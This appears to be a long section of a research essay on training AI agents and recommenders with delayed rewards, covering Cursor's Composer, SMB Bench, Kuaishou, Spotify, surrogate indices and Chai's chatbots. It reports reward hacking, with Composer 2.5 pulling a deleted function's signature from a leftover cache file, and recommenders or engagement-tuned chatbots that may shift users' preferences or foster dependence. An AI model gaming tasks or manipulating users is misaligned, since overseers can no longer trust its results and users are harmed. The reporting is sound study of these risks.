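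Some stale data is acceptable in training. In its simulated training, Cursor produces a new version every five to fifteen minutes while longer attempts by older versions are still running. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies the infrastructure, says in the same interview that this may reduce the quality of the updates by a few percent, but that keeping the processors busy more than makes up for it. *Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning Can Suffice for Long-Horizon Interactive Agents* (2026), however, lists the reuse of stale data among the practices that hold back agents on long tasks. Both can be right if stale data does little harm after a delay of minutes but a lot after many versions.

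Another drawback of live feedback is that each request yields only one attempt. GRPO requires comparing several attempts at the same task, which a developer can get in a simulation by running the task 16 or 128 times. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes training without live users, in which the model makes eight attempts at each prepared task. The training data include thousands of examples where the right response is no edit, so the model can learn, without annoying users, when not to suggest an edit.

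Despite these drawbacks, Cassano expects the live cycle to get longer. He says Cursor has been shortening it to make training stable while the company works out the right settings, but will have to lengthen it again as Composer takes on longer tasks.

### Longer tasks since March 2026

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work increasingly in the background and return to the user only every few hours, or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. At the time of writing, they were adapting the live training to this kind of feedback.

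The change would mainly lengthen the span of work that gets credit, since one user verdict would cover hundreds of the agent's decisions. It would do less to account for late consequences, because a user who judges a feature on delivery still doesn't know whether it will fail in production three weeks later.

Cursor's publications about longer tasks mostly concern prepared tasks. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush describe training on attempts that take hundreds of actions and exceed the amount of text the model can process at once. The model summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The final reward therefore also trains it to write summaries that help it later in the task, so in this limited sense Composer learns to prepare for its own future work.

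Cursor launched Composer 2.5 in May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Its training addresses the credit assignment problem that such long attempts create. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake barely affects the final reward. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and checks how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to have similar probabilities without the hint, for that turn only. It also still uses the reward for the whole attempt.

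Composer also found exploits in prepared tasks. In one kind of task, Cursor removes a feature from a codebase and asks the model to rebuild it. Composer 2.5 once recovered the signature of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. Cursor found this through automated monitoring, and the case did not involve users' reactions.

Cursor and Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI have since trained models together. According to Cursor, their Grok 4.5 learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data that record developers working with agents. Learning from such records is different from being rewarded for how the work turned out. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that a later model's reinforcement learning was weighted towards problems that take many hours. If the agent works for those hours and gets a single score for the whole attempt, its incentivized episode is longer than the hour that Composer's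 live feedback covered. The announcements of Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.7 mention no reward from slower user feedback.

### One score for the whole task

*Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (Luan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents can learn when the only feedback is a total at the end of a task. The agents take from 10 to more than 200 turns per task. At each turn, the method picks one of several steering settings, which adjust the model's internal activations to curb habits such as overthinking. Over many tasks, it learns which settings work, without changing the model's weights.

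The theory treats the score for task *b* as a sum of rewards for the single turns, which the learner never gets to see:

$$R_b = \sum_{t \in b} r_{t,A_t}$$

Here *A*ₜ is the setting used at turn *t*. If an agent used one setting for 60 turns and another for 40, and the total came to 70, we couldn't tell how much each setting contributed. The simple solution is to keep one setting for the whole task, so that the total can be attributed to it.

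Luan and colleagues let the setting change during a task. Before each turn, the learner gets a prediction of how well each setting will do, based on the model's activations. After the task, the learner compares the total with these predictions. It corrects its estimates only after tasks in which it happened to use the same setting throughout, and gives those tasks extra weight to make up for the tasks it leaves out.

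They prove a bound on regret, measured here against the best single setting. If every hint is off by the same amount *e*, the main term grows as

$$e\sqrt{KTL}$$

where *K* is the number of settings, *T* the total number of turns and *L* the length of each task. For the same total number of turns, making tasks four times as long doubles this term. Halving the error of the hints halves it.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the model solved 65% of the tasks with the method, 62% with either a fixed setting or a learner that kept one setting per task, and 55% without steering. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, it solved 34.8% with the method and 32.6% with the fixed setting, a difference of two tasks. These benchmark experiments don't test how well the method works with feedback from users.

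The theory also assumes that a choice at one turn doesn't affect the rewards available at later turns. This is false for a real coding agent, since a search at turn 5 may determine whether an edit at turn 50 succeeds. The learner compares settings by their totals, so it can't learn that one setting early in a task makes a different one work better later. Its reward comes at the end, but it doesn't learn to prepare for later turns. Composer's training on long tasks doesn't have this restriction, because it computes a reward over the entire attempt and can credit the search at turn 5 for the edit at turn 50.

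## A ninety-day business with delayed consequences: SMB Bench

In a simulator, an agent can face the results of decisions it made months earlier without anyone having to wait months. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes SMB Bench, a simulator in which a language model buys produce for a wholesaler over 90 simulated days. FutureWorld's agents wait a real day for outcomes they can't influence, whereas in SMB Bench the delay is simulated and much of what happens late in the quarter depends on what the agent bought early on.

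### The buying desk

The wholesaler sells 18 to 20 perishable items to walk-in shoppers and to six regular customers, all restaurants or caterers. Each morning the model starts a new conversation with its instructions, a status dashboard and its own notebook. It can make up to 60 tool calls to search the records, compare suppliers' prices, place orders and update the notebook. It then ends the day, and fixed rules determine deliveries, sales and spoilage.

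A poor purchase can do damage that shows up only later. If an item sells out at midday, recorded sales will be lower than demand, and a buyer who relies on them will order too little again. Regular customers who receive less than they ordered also cut their later orders in some quarters. If deliveries are 10% short for three weeks, the wholesaler loses two-thirds of a customer's volume.

The model can prevent short deliveries by switching on "shortfall cover", which buys missing produce at a local market for about 2.5 times the wholesale price. Suppose a case costs $10 wholesale and a restaurant pays $14 for it. Buying it locally costs about $25, a loss of $11, while failing to deliver it costs only 70 cents in compensation. A buyer who considered only that day's profit would not deliver the case. Cover pays for itself through the orders it preserves over the following weeks, though it uses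 cash that the buyer may need for stock.

SMB Bench gives one grade, after the last day, equal to the change in the value of the business minus two deductions that discourage the buyer from neglecting what happens afterward. The first writes off stock that the business is unlikely to sell before it spoils. The second applies if short deliveries have led customers to order less, and is an estimate of the sales the business will lose as a result over the next 28 days. In Carlsmith's terms, the incentivized episode still ends with the quarter, because the later losses are only predicted. But deducting them gives the buyer a reason to look after customers even in the final week.

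Each of six businesses comes in three versions, called normal, customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters. Customers react to short deliveries in all but the normal quarters, and in supplier-shock quarters the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from Day 21. The model sees the same information on the first morning, Day 0, in all three versions, so Bansal and colleagues can check whether it changes its behaviour because of the delayed consequences or would have changed it anyway.

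### How untrained models ran the business

Bansal and colleagues tested 16 models over 859 quarters. A fixed buying rule that uses no notes made an average profit of $6,412 per quarter. Only three models did better: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ($7,749), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ($7,703) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ($7,275). The weakest model lost $8,667. A scripted expert that covered every customer from Day 0 made $10,795.

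Bansal and colleagues examined the notes of nine models in more detail. All nine bought less produce than the fixed rule, and in 107 of 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. GPT-6 Astra once recorded that broccoli had sold out seven days in a row, but it kept ordering too little and ran out on nine of the next ten days. Two OpenAI models wrote that they should restock an item in 50 cases, but raised the order in only eight of them. When the researchers replayed these episodes with the extra orders placed, the value of the quarter rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

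Models did no better with lost customers. Customers reacted to short deliveries in 323 quarters, and models linked the falling orders to their own shortfalls in 69 of them (21.4%). In 12 of the 323 (3.7%), they wrote this down and also covered all six customers within three mornings. Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 quarters but never acted on it in time. On Day 33 of one quarter, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand for the falling orders, and it didn't switch on cover until Day 71.

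These percentages understate how often customers were safe, because a model that covers every customer early has no falling orders to explain. Gemini 4 Argon had full cover by Day 14 in all 18 of its customer-loss quarters. The 69 quarters with a written explanation better measure the gap between noticing and acting. Only 17% of those explanations led to full cover within three mornings.

Between Day 14 and Day 88, Claude Fable 5.1 raised the share of customers' order lines under cover by 13 percentage points in customer-loss quarters and by 26 points in normal quarters, where there was nothing to learn. Without the normal quarters as a control, the 13-point increase would have looked like learning from experience. None of the 15 models compared this way showed a reliably larger increase when customers were reacting.

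Some models may have lacked evidence as well as follow-through. In both versions of the business, Grok 4.7 found no sign in eight days of history that short deliveries reduced later orders, and left cover off. This did no harm in the normal quarter, but in the other quarter uncovered customers' orders fell to between 11% and 20% of their usual volume. One run of Gemini 4 Argon had better evidence because it covered two customers on Day 2 and left four exposed, which in effect created a control group. By Day 10 the four exposed customers had roughly halved their orders while the two covered ones had not, and the model covered the rest that morning.

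### Noticing and acting in other simulations

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a "knowing-doing gap" in much simpler tasks. Small models chose repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. They reasoned correctly about what to do 87% of the time, but even then they chose the option with the highest reward so far 64% of the time. Reinforcement learning narrowed this gap.

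*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) found a similar gap in a 26-week supply-chain simulation. Four models correctly named 84–88% of hidden problems, such as a congested port, usually within a week. Two of them still had higher costs than a rule that ignored every warning sign. These two had the fewest stockouts of the four in weeks they diagnosed correctly, and their records suggest they paid more for protection than it was worth. Agents can therefore do too much about a delayed effect as well as too little.

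The models in STOCKTAKE probably noticed more than those in SMB Bench because their problems were easier to diagnose. Their prompt described the possible causes, they had to explain their beliefs with every order, and their orders couldn't affect the hidden problems. A model in SMB Bench has to suspect that its own earlier decisions caused the problem, and nobody asks it to explain its beliefs.

Fixed rules also do well in other business simulations. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), models ran a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million. In *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), they ran an online clothing shop. In *CEO Arena* (2026), eight models and a rule-based manager ran competing companies.

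| Study | Simulated time | Models that beat the best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | 90 days | 3 of 16 |
| Deb and Krishnan | 26 weeks | 2 of 4 |
| Raghuvanshi and colleagues | 30 to 45 days | 0 of 7 |
| Chen and colleagues | 500 days | 0 of 16 |
| *CEO Arena* | 500 days | 3 of 8 |

The first row uses the fixed buying rule and leaves out the scripted expert, which beat every model. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the models, because the rules draw on earlier trials while a model has to learn about the business during a single run. Chen and colleagues searched over many versions of their rule and report the best one, and *CEO Arena* chose its rule in a separate search over 75 simulated worlds.

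A long horizon is only part of the difficulty. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, no model they tested finished with more cash than it started with. However, 50 days may be too short to recover the cost of winning customers.

CEO-Bench scores only the cash left on the final day, so remaining customers add nothing to the score. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol reduced its customer base to zero by day 420 and still finished with $11.3 million. SMB Bench charges for lost future sales, which makes running down the customer base less attractive.

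Memory may also explain some of the failures. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could remember earlier tasks with the same agents starting each task afresh. The best system used its memory to gain 25.4% of the improvement still available to it. That system kept the whole conversation. The same model did worse when it had to rely on a notepad, as buyers in SMB Bench do. Gemini 4 Argon often tried to save more text than the SMB Bench notepad accepted at once, and in 15 of its 54 quarters it went at least 40 days without saving a note.

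### Training on the last month of the quarter

Bansal and colleagues then trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on four businesses. They used a fifth to choose the method and instructions, and a sixth for a final test.

In early experiments, the researchers had tried a short-term reward that scored single decisions about restocking onions. The scores rose, but profit over the full 90 days fell. Large orders of one item could look good on their own while filling the storeroom, spoiling later, or using up cash needed for other items. The researchers therefore switched to a reward based on the whole quarter's result.

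Running all 90 days for every attempt would have been expensive, so they started from quarters that stronger models had already played. They picked a morning between Day 60 and Day 85, replayed the recorded decisions up to that point, and let Qwen take over. Qwen played from that morning to the end of the quarter four times, with the same random events each time. An attempt earned 1 if it finished without a failure and made more profit than the original run, and 0 otherwise.

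The update compares each attempt with the other three. If *R* is an attempt's reward and *R̄* the share of the four attempts that succeeded, the attempt's weight in the update is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

$$A = \frac{R - \bar{R}}{\bar{R}}$$

If one of a morning's four attempts succeeds, it gets a weight of +3 and the others get −1. If two succeed, the successes get +1 and the failures get −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, the weights are 0 and the model learns nothing from that morning. The whole training run had only 64 attempts, half of them from mornings with mixed results.

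Each reward therefore covered 5 to 30 of the 90 simulated mornings and weighted every decision in that span equally. Another model had played the earlier days, and Qwen was not rewarded or penalised for them, so it never practised choosing cover on Day 0 and dealing with the consequences for three months.

The charge for future lost sales partly made up for this. In one group of four attempts that began on Day 66, only one beat the original run. It had switched on cover for everyone on Day 82, which made its charge between $226 and $398 lower than those of the other three. Much of the benefit of such a late decision comes after the quarter ends, so the model was learning partly from the simulator's estimate of what customers would do next.

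A one-bit reward doesn't reflect the size of a win or loss. In another group, two attempts beat the original profit by $907 and $748, while two fell short by $94 and $105 and got the same −1 that a disastrous run would have got. The researchers also tried rewards in dollars, with a penalty of $65,000 for runs that broke down. If one attempt broke down and the other three finished about $45,000 above that penalty, each of those three got a weight of about +15, even if it had performed poorly. Over the first four updates, the share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69% with this method, compared with 94% for the one-bit reward.

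In Cursor's live training, feedback can be stale and the model gets only one attempt at each request. Simulation avoids both problems because the current model can run through a month four times from the same morning before the next update. The drawback is that the agent learns how the simulator's customers behave. Bansal and colleagues based walk-in demand on public retail data but wrote their own rules for how customers react to short deliveries, and real restaurants may be more or less forgiving.

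Raghuvanshi and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen3.5-27B, on five tasks in simulated time. Its average score on other tasks in the same shop rose from 0.136 to 0.373 out of 1. To make cheating harder, they closed the loopholes they had found in earlier trials and checked that a program built to exploit them scored poorly.

### Results on the unseen business

For the final test, the trained and untrained versions of Qwen each ran the sixth business for 12 quarters with identical instructions.

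| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Times the model switched cover off during a quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with losses above $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Quarters with full cover from Day 0 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Recognized that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Order after a long stockout, relative to the item's average | 1.11 | 1.18 |

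Most clearly, the trained model kept customers covered more consistently. In the untrained model's worst quarter, a restaurant placed a normal order for onions after a partly short delivery. The model apparently treated this as evidence that shortfalls didn't affect later orders, and compared only the small compensation payment with the high cost of cover. It switched cover off 31 times over two days and lost $13,913 by the end of the quarter.

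Recognition barely changed, so the training seems to have affected how the model used its knowledge more than the knowledge itself. However, the recognition measure is about demand hidden by empty shelves, and the biggest change in behaviour was in protection for regular customers. Order sizes after a stockout, the behaviour that most closely matches the recognition measure, rose only modestly.

The improvement in profit is less certain. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, which gives a 95% range of roughly −$700 to +$3,700. On the fifth business, the trained model had the higher average only because the untrained one broke down in one quarter and received a score of −$25,000. Among completed quarters, the untrained model averaged $3,279 and the trained model $2,419.

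The individual results also give reason to doubt that the gain came mainly from protecting customers better. In all four customer-loss quarters, the untrained model already delivered everything its customers ordered, yet the trained model averaged about $1,060 more. It also gained about $1,190 in normal quarters, where customers don't react to short deliveries. These two groups of quarters account for about half of the overall gain, so unless the difference is chance, training must have improved other purchasing decisions too.

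Consistent cover was also expensive. The trained model spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency local produce, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. An affordable wholesale offer had been available in time for about 90% of the trained model's spending. Deliveries took about 1.3 days, but the model kept less than a day's stock on average, possibly because its instructions warned against holding items until they had to be marked down. In 5 of the 12 quarters, it ran so short of cash that some of the cover it had switched on failed.

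### A goal supplied by the prompt

SMB Bench tests whether a model can act on delayed effects when asked to. Every prompt stated the objective and how the business would be valued. A model motivated only to follow its instructions would therefore have the same reason to protect future orders as one that had come to be motivated by the wholesaler's profits.

The instructions for the final test went further and told the model to cover every customer from the first morning. On the fifth business, changes to the instructions raised the untrained model's average result from −$8,599 to +$1,216, partly by preventing breakdowns. Training then added $1,203. When the instructions made an exception for cover that was clearly uneconomic, the average shortfall in deliveries rose from 8 to 456 kilograms. The model's behaviour depended so much on this one clause that it may have no lasting goal of its own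 about keeping customers.

Failures are just as hard to interpret. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) points out that an agent can act poorly because it has mistaken beliefs about the situation, prefers a bad result, or fails to act on its beliefs and preferences. A note that correctly explains the falling orders makes mistaken beliefs less likely, but the model might still have given later sales too little weight or not followed through.

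The trained model's behavior at the end of the quarter is also ambiguous. It planned to buy nothing on the last day because produce arriving afterwards would be "worthless at close". An agent that cared about nothing after Day 89 would do this, but so would one that was simply applying the valuation rules in its prompt.

To test motivation, researchers would have to remove the quarterly objective from the prompt. They could ask both versions of Qwen only to handle today's orders and see whether the trained one gave up more of today's profit to protect later sales. They would also need to rule out the possibility that it was switching on cover out of habit, for example by including a restaurant that has announced it will close next week. A model that cared about later sales would have little reason to pay for cover there, but one acting out of habit would probably pay anyway.

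## Recommenders and chatbots trained on whether users return

In SMB Bench, a programmed rule determines whether a restaurant keeps ordering. Streaming and video companies have spent years training recommender systems on the same kind of outcome, whether real users come back. These systems choose which videos, podcasts or posts each user sees, which influences whether the user returns the next day or the next month. Retention is the share of users who come back.

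### Why return visits are hard to learn from

By 2023 the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou was rewarding part of its recommender for return visits. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes the system and the problems its developers had to solve. A user may watch dozens of videos before leaving, and the next visit gives a single result for all of them. Much of that result is unrelated to the videos, because retention differs between weekdays and weekends, news events disturb it, and heavy users tend to come back whatever they watched. The result also arrives hours or days later, when the policy may have changed.

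Some effects take much longer to appear. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. According to the participants, a change in how a social media app ranks content can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users.

### Kuaishou: rewarding the time until the next visit

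Kuaishou's system, RLUR, influences which videos a user sees by weighting the predictions of eight existing models. The models predict how the user will respond to each candidate video, for example by watching to the end, liking it or following its creator. Each time the app requests more videos, RLUR chooses a weight between 0 and 4 for each model. The app multiplies each prediction by its weight, adds up the results for each video, and shows the six videos with the highest totals.

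A session lasts from the moment a user opens the app until they leave. If *T*ᵢ is the time between the end of session *i* and the start of the next one, RLUR tries to minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-1}\, T_i$$

Cai and colleagues apply a discount factor of 0.95 per session, which gives an effective horizon of 20 sessions. That is five days for someone who opens the app four times a day, and ten weeks for someone who opens it twice a week. They don't discount within a session. If they had applied 0.95 to every request, a request made 50 steps before the user left would have received only about 8% of the full weight.

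All the requests in a session share the credit for the next gap and, with less weight, for the gaps after it. A value function estimates the total still to come, so the update can account for sessions that haven't happened yet. RLUR can therefore gain reward by showing something today that makes the user easier to bring back next week.

To reduce noise, RLUR divides each gap by a prediction of how long the user would stay away. Suppose the prediction is 5 hours for a heavy user and 15 hours for an occasional one, and both return after 10 hours. The heavy user's absence counts as 2 and the occasional user's as 0.67. RLUR caps this ratio at 3, so an absence ten times as long as predicted counts no more than one three times as long. Cai and colleagues don't explain how they treat users who never return and so have no gap to measure. Dropping those sessions would remove the worst failures from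 the training data, much as dropping broken tool calls did for Composer.

RLUR also has separate policies for very active and less active users, and a term that stabilizes training when the policy has moved away from the version that chose the weights. It also gives immediate reward for watch time, for interactions such as likes and comments, and for reaching unfamiliar situations. This reward counts as much in training as return visits do, so the deployed policy was not trained on retention alone.

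Cai and colleagues first compared several versions in a simulator built from public logs of user behaviour:

| Method | Average days until return | Users who return the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning method (TD3) | 2.009 | 59.2% |
| RLUR's basic version, next gap only (γ = 0) | 2.001 | 59.6% |
| RLUR's basic version, later gaps too (γ = 0.9) | 1.961 | 60.1% |
| Full RLUR | 1.892 | 61.8% |

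The second and third rows differ only in whether later sessions count. Counting them shortened the average absence by 2%, while the noise reduction and other additions shortened it by a further 3.5%. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures.

In a live test against an older method for choosing the weights, the differences levelled off after about 100 days. Users opened the app 0.45% more often, the number of daily users rose by 0.2%, and next-day retention rose by 0.053%. If 60% of users normally return the next day, the retention increase amounts to about three extra users in 10,000. Detecting it in a single day's data would take roughly 19 million users in each group. Cai and colleagues consider even a 0.01% difference significant at Kuaishou's scale. But the test compared two whole systems, so it can't show how much of the gain came from counting later visits.

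### Spotify: predicting two months of listening

Researchers at Spotify worked on a problem with a longer wait and simpler decisions. The service has to recommend a new podcast to some users to find out whether people like it. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) defines success as the number of days on which a user listens to the show in the 59 days after first trying it. Waiting for that number would mean recommending shows for two months without knowing how well they do. Checking only whether the user returns on the second day would be faster, but it predicts lasting interest poorly.

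The method learns from older shows how early listening relates to later listening. Suppose a typical show gets 1.2 days of listening per user in the first ten days and 3.4 days in total, and that among older shows each extra early day went with another 1.5 days later, or 2.5 extra days in total. If a new show gets 1.6 days in its first ten, the predicted total is 3.4 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 4.4 days. With data from only a few users, the model moves its estimate only part of the way from 3.4 to 4.4. It revises the estimate every day, and by day 60 it uses the first users' actual listening instead of a prediction.

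A bandit algorithm then uses these estimates. It chooses repeatedly among options and learns how good each one is, without modelling how one choice changes the situation for the next. Spotify's version draws a random value for each show from the range plausible given the data, and recommends the show with the highest draw. Shows with little data have a wide range, so they sometimes get the highest draw, and the algorithm learns more about them by recommending them.

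McDonald and colleagues fitted the model to 200 shows from late 2021 and tested it on 200 shows from early 2022. Given enough listeners, eight days of data accounted for half of the variation between shows, and a month accounted for 95%. They then replayed 180 days of recommendations using recorded listening. The version that waited for full results did badly for the first two months. The version based on the second day kept up for about a month, then settled on a few mediocre shows. The prediction method came closest to an imaginary system that received all 59 days of data immediately. These tests used logged data, so they don't show how live users would have reacted.

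### The surrogate index

Economists use the same idea to estimate the effects of policies. In *The Surrogate Index* (2025), Athey, Chetty and colleagues combine two datasets. One comes from an experiment that recorded early results, such as employment in the first few quarters after a training programme, but has not yet run long enough to record the late result. The other covers people for whom both early and late results are known, but not who received the programme. With *S* for the early results and *Y* for the late one, the surrogate index is the average late result among people with the same early results:

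$$\mu(s) = E[\,Y \mid S = s\,]$$

The estimated effect of a treatment is then the difference it makes to the average index:

$$\hat{\tau} = E[\,\mu(S) \mid W = 1\,] - E[\,\mu(S) \mid W = 0\,]$$

Here *W* is 1 for people who received the treatment and 0 for those who didn't. The full version also accounts for characteristics such as age. For a job training programme in California, Athey and colleagues found that employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the effect over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the long-term data.

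The method requires a fair comparison between treated and untreated people, and the relationship between early and late results must be the same in both datasets. Its most demanding assumption is surrogacy, which means that the treatment affects the late results only through the early ones, so once we know the early results *S*, also knowing the treatment *W* doesn't help us predict the late results *Y*.

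Suppose a video app tests a ranking that favours sensational titles. The late result is the number of days a user is active in the sixth month, and the only early sign is *S*, the number of days the user is active in the first week. In past data, the late result averaged 4 + 2*S*. The new ranking makes people curious, but it also makes some of them trust the app less, which lowers the sixth-month average by two active days.

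| Ranking | Active days in first week | Predicted days in sixth month | Actual days in sixth month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 3.0 | 10 | 10 |
| Sensational | 3.5 | 11 | 9 |

The index predicts a gain of one day, but the ranking causes a loss of one day. The prediction is wrong because the effect of lost trust doesn't pass through first-week activity. Adding a survey question about trust to the early signs might correct it.

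The slope of 2 could also be misleading. People with more free time are more active in both periods, so some of the relationship isn't causal. If an extra day in the first week causes only half an extra day in the sixth month, a harmless change that adds half a day in the first week would add 0.25 days in the sixth month, but the index would predict 1. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that hidden causes like free time lead companies to overestimate long-term effects, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method designed to account for them.

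Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, write that strong surrogate conditions "almost always fail in practice". Athey and colleagues point out that the two datasets can't reveal this failure, because neither contains both the treatment and the late result. Detecting it requires at least a few long experiments.

### How companies use early signs now

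Most experts at the 2026 workshop thought early signs are rarely misleading, and Sigerson and colleagues cite 200 tests at Netflix in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. They also found that the early version of the later measure, such as daily use in the first week, is often hard to beat.

The exceptions mostly involve content quality, pricing, and games that push users hard to spend money. Facebook once turned off some of the quality rules in its ranking, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had overtaken the comparison group's within three months. Platforms rarely run tests this long, so nobody has a systematic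 count of such reversals.

An early measure that works for judging past changes can also stop working once people try to raise it. One participant described a platform on which activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60 days. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification that day, but there would be no reason to expect this to affect activity at 60 days. A learning algorithm makes this problem more likely because it searches for whatever increases the predicted result, including actions that were rare or absent in the data used to make the prediction.

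Recent systems still rely heavily on predictors. Netflix's *GenRec* (2026), a recommender built on a language model, uses separate models to estimate how strongly each kind of viewing is associated with long-term satisfaction, and gives the more valuable kinds more weight in training. Netflix chose this approach because the long-term measures are noisy and arrive late. Pinterest's *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) also builds its rewards from early behaviour, and finds saves and downloads especially informative on a site where people look for visual ideas.

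Kuaishou has kept working on long-term rewards. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) rewards a policy for the lasting relationship between a viewer and a creator, and reports a 0.021% rise in weekly retention on Kuaishou's video feed. *SaFRO* (2026), which concerns the app's search function, compares a new method with older ones, including RLUR. Researchers also use retention to evaluate systems trained in other ways. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) added components for watch time, sharing and new content to a recommender in Brazil, and found that 0.19% more users were still active on day 7.

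### A month in the reward, one step in the learner

RLUR and Spotify's bandit both learn from what users do over weeks, but they give the learner different reasons to look ahead.

| | Kuaishou's RLUR | Spotify's bandit |
|---|---|---|
| What the reward measures | Gaps before this visit's return and later ones, plus immediate feedback | Days of listening over 59 days |
| Decisions that share a reward | All requests in a session, and those in earlier sessions | One recommendation |
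| Gain from preparing for its own later decisions | Yes | No |

Spotify's bandit learns to recommend shows that people still listen to after a month. It does this without planning ahead, because the reward for each recommendation includes listening over the next 59 days. The algorithm recommends shows whose appeal is uncertain partly to learn more about them, but its designers built in this exploration, so it was not learned from rewards.

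An outcome predictor could do the same for a coding agent. A developer could train a model on past patches to estimate, from the code and its test results, the chance that a new patch will still work after three weeks. The agent would get this estimate as its reward within a minute. Training would favour patches that last, but the agent would gain nothing by keeping its access for three weeks or making its next task easier, because nothing it did later could change the score. A person's judgement of how useful the patch will be could replace the predictor's estimate.

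The length of the incentivized episode depends on when the developer stops replacing predictions with results. Carlsmith does not count predicted consequences as part of the episode, so the coding agent's episode would end when the predictor read the code and tests. In Spotify's system, real listening gradually replaces the forecast, so a recommendation's effects can change the reward for 59 days. If Spotify froze each estimate after ten days, later effects of a recommendation would not change its reward. The learner would then favour recommendations that made the first ten days look promising, whether or not people kept listening.

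Learning from predicted long-term results can also produce better decisions than learning from short-term results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared policies for choosing which customers to target. A policy trained on revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the company's existing approach, while one trained on predicted revenue over 18 months did. The second policy performed much like one trained on actual 18-month revenue, although this comparison had little statistical power.

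A one-step reward removes only the pressure to plan across later decisions. A model trained this way could still acquire a longer-term goal than its training required, like Carlsmith's coin collector.

### A chatbot selected for engagement

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tried to make these chatbots more engaging without updating the language model that wrote their replies. For each turn, this model, which had 6 billion parameters, wrote four possible replies. A much smaller reward model scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring one.

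Irvine and colleagues trained three versions of the reward model on the logs to learn which replies users liked. The first predicted whether the conversation would continue, the second whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the third whether both would happen. They tested each version on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared these groups with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

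| What the reward model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative changes, with margins of about 4.5 percentage points. If 10% of users normally remained after 30 days, the best version would have kept about 13%. The paper's summary links a 70% increase in conversation length to the 30% increase in retention, but the group with the best retention had conversations only 16.8% longer. The published text still has placeholders in place of some other results, which is a reason to treat the details with some care.

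The version that produced the longest conversations was the worst of the three at bringing people back, so a company that wanted users to return would have chosen the wrong version if it rewarded length alone. But none of the versions learned from return visits. Their labels depended on what the user did within the next few messages, so a reward that covers only minutes can improve retention after 30 days. If Chai then kept the version with the best retention, month-long results would influence the system through the company's choice between versions.

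Users might return because they enjoy the conversations or because they have become dependent on the chatbot, and retention counts both as success. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, review studies that link prolonged chatbot use to loneliness, emotional dependence and less inclination to help others. They note that safety tests usually cover a single session and would miss changes that build up over weeks. They want developers to combine long-term conversation records with established measures of wellbeing, and to use the results in training. Like training on retention, this would base rewards on outcomes over a longer period, but the rewards would depend on how users are doing as well as on whether they return.

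### When the system changes what users want

A recommender can increase engagement by finding what a user likes, or by changing what the user likes into something easier to supply. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies the second possibility in a simulation. Each simulated user's preference was a point on a circle, and most users started near the same point. Users tended to choose items close to their current preference, and over time their preferences moved towards what they expected the recommender to keep offering. Users chose more predictably in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from users whose preferences ended up there.

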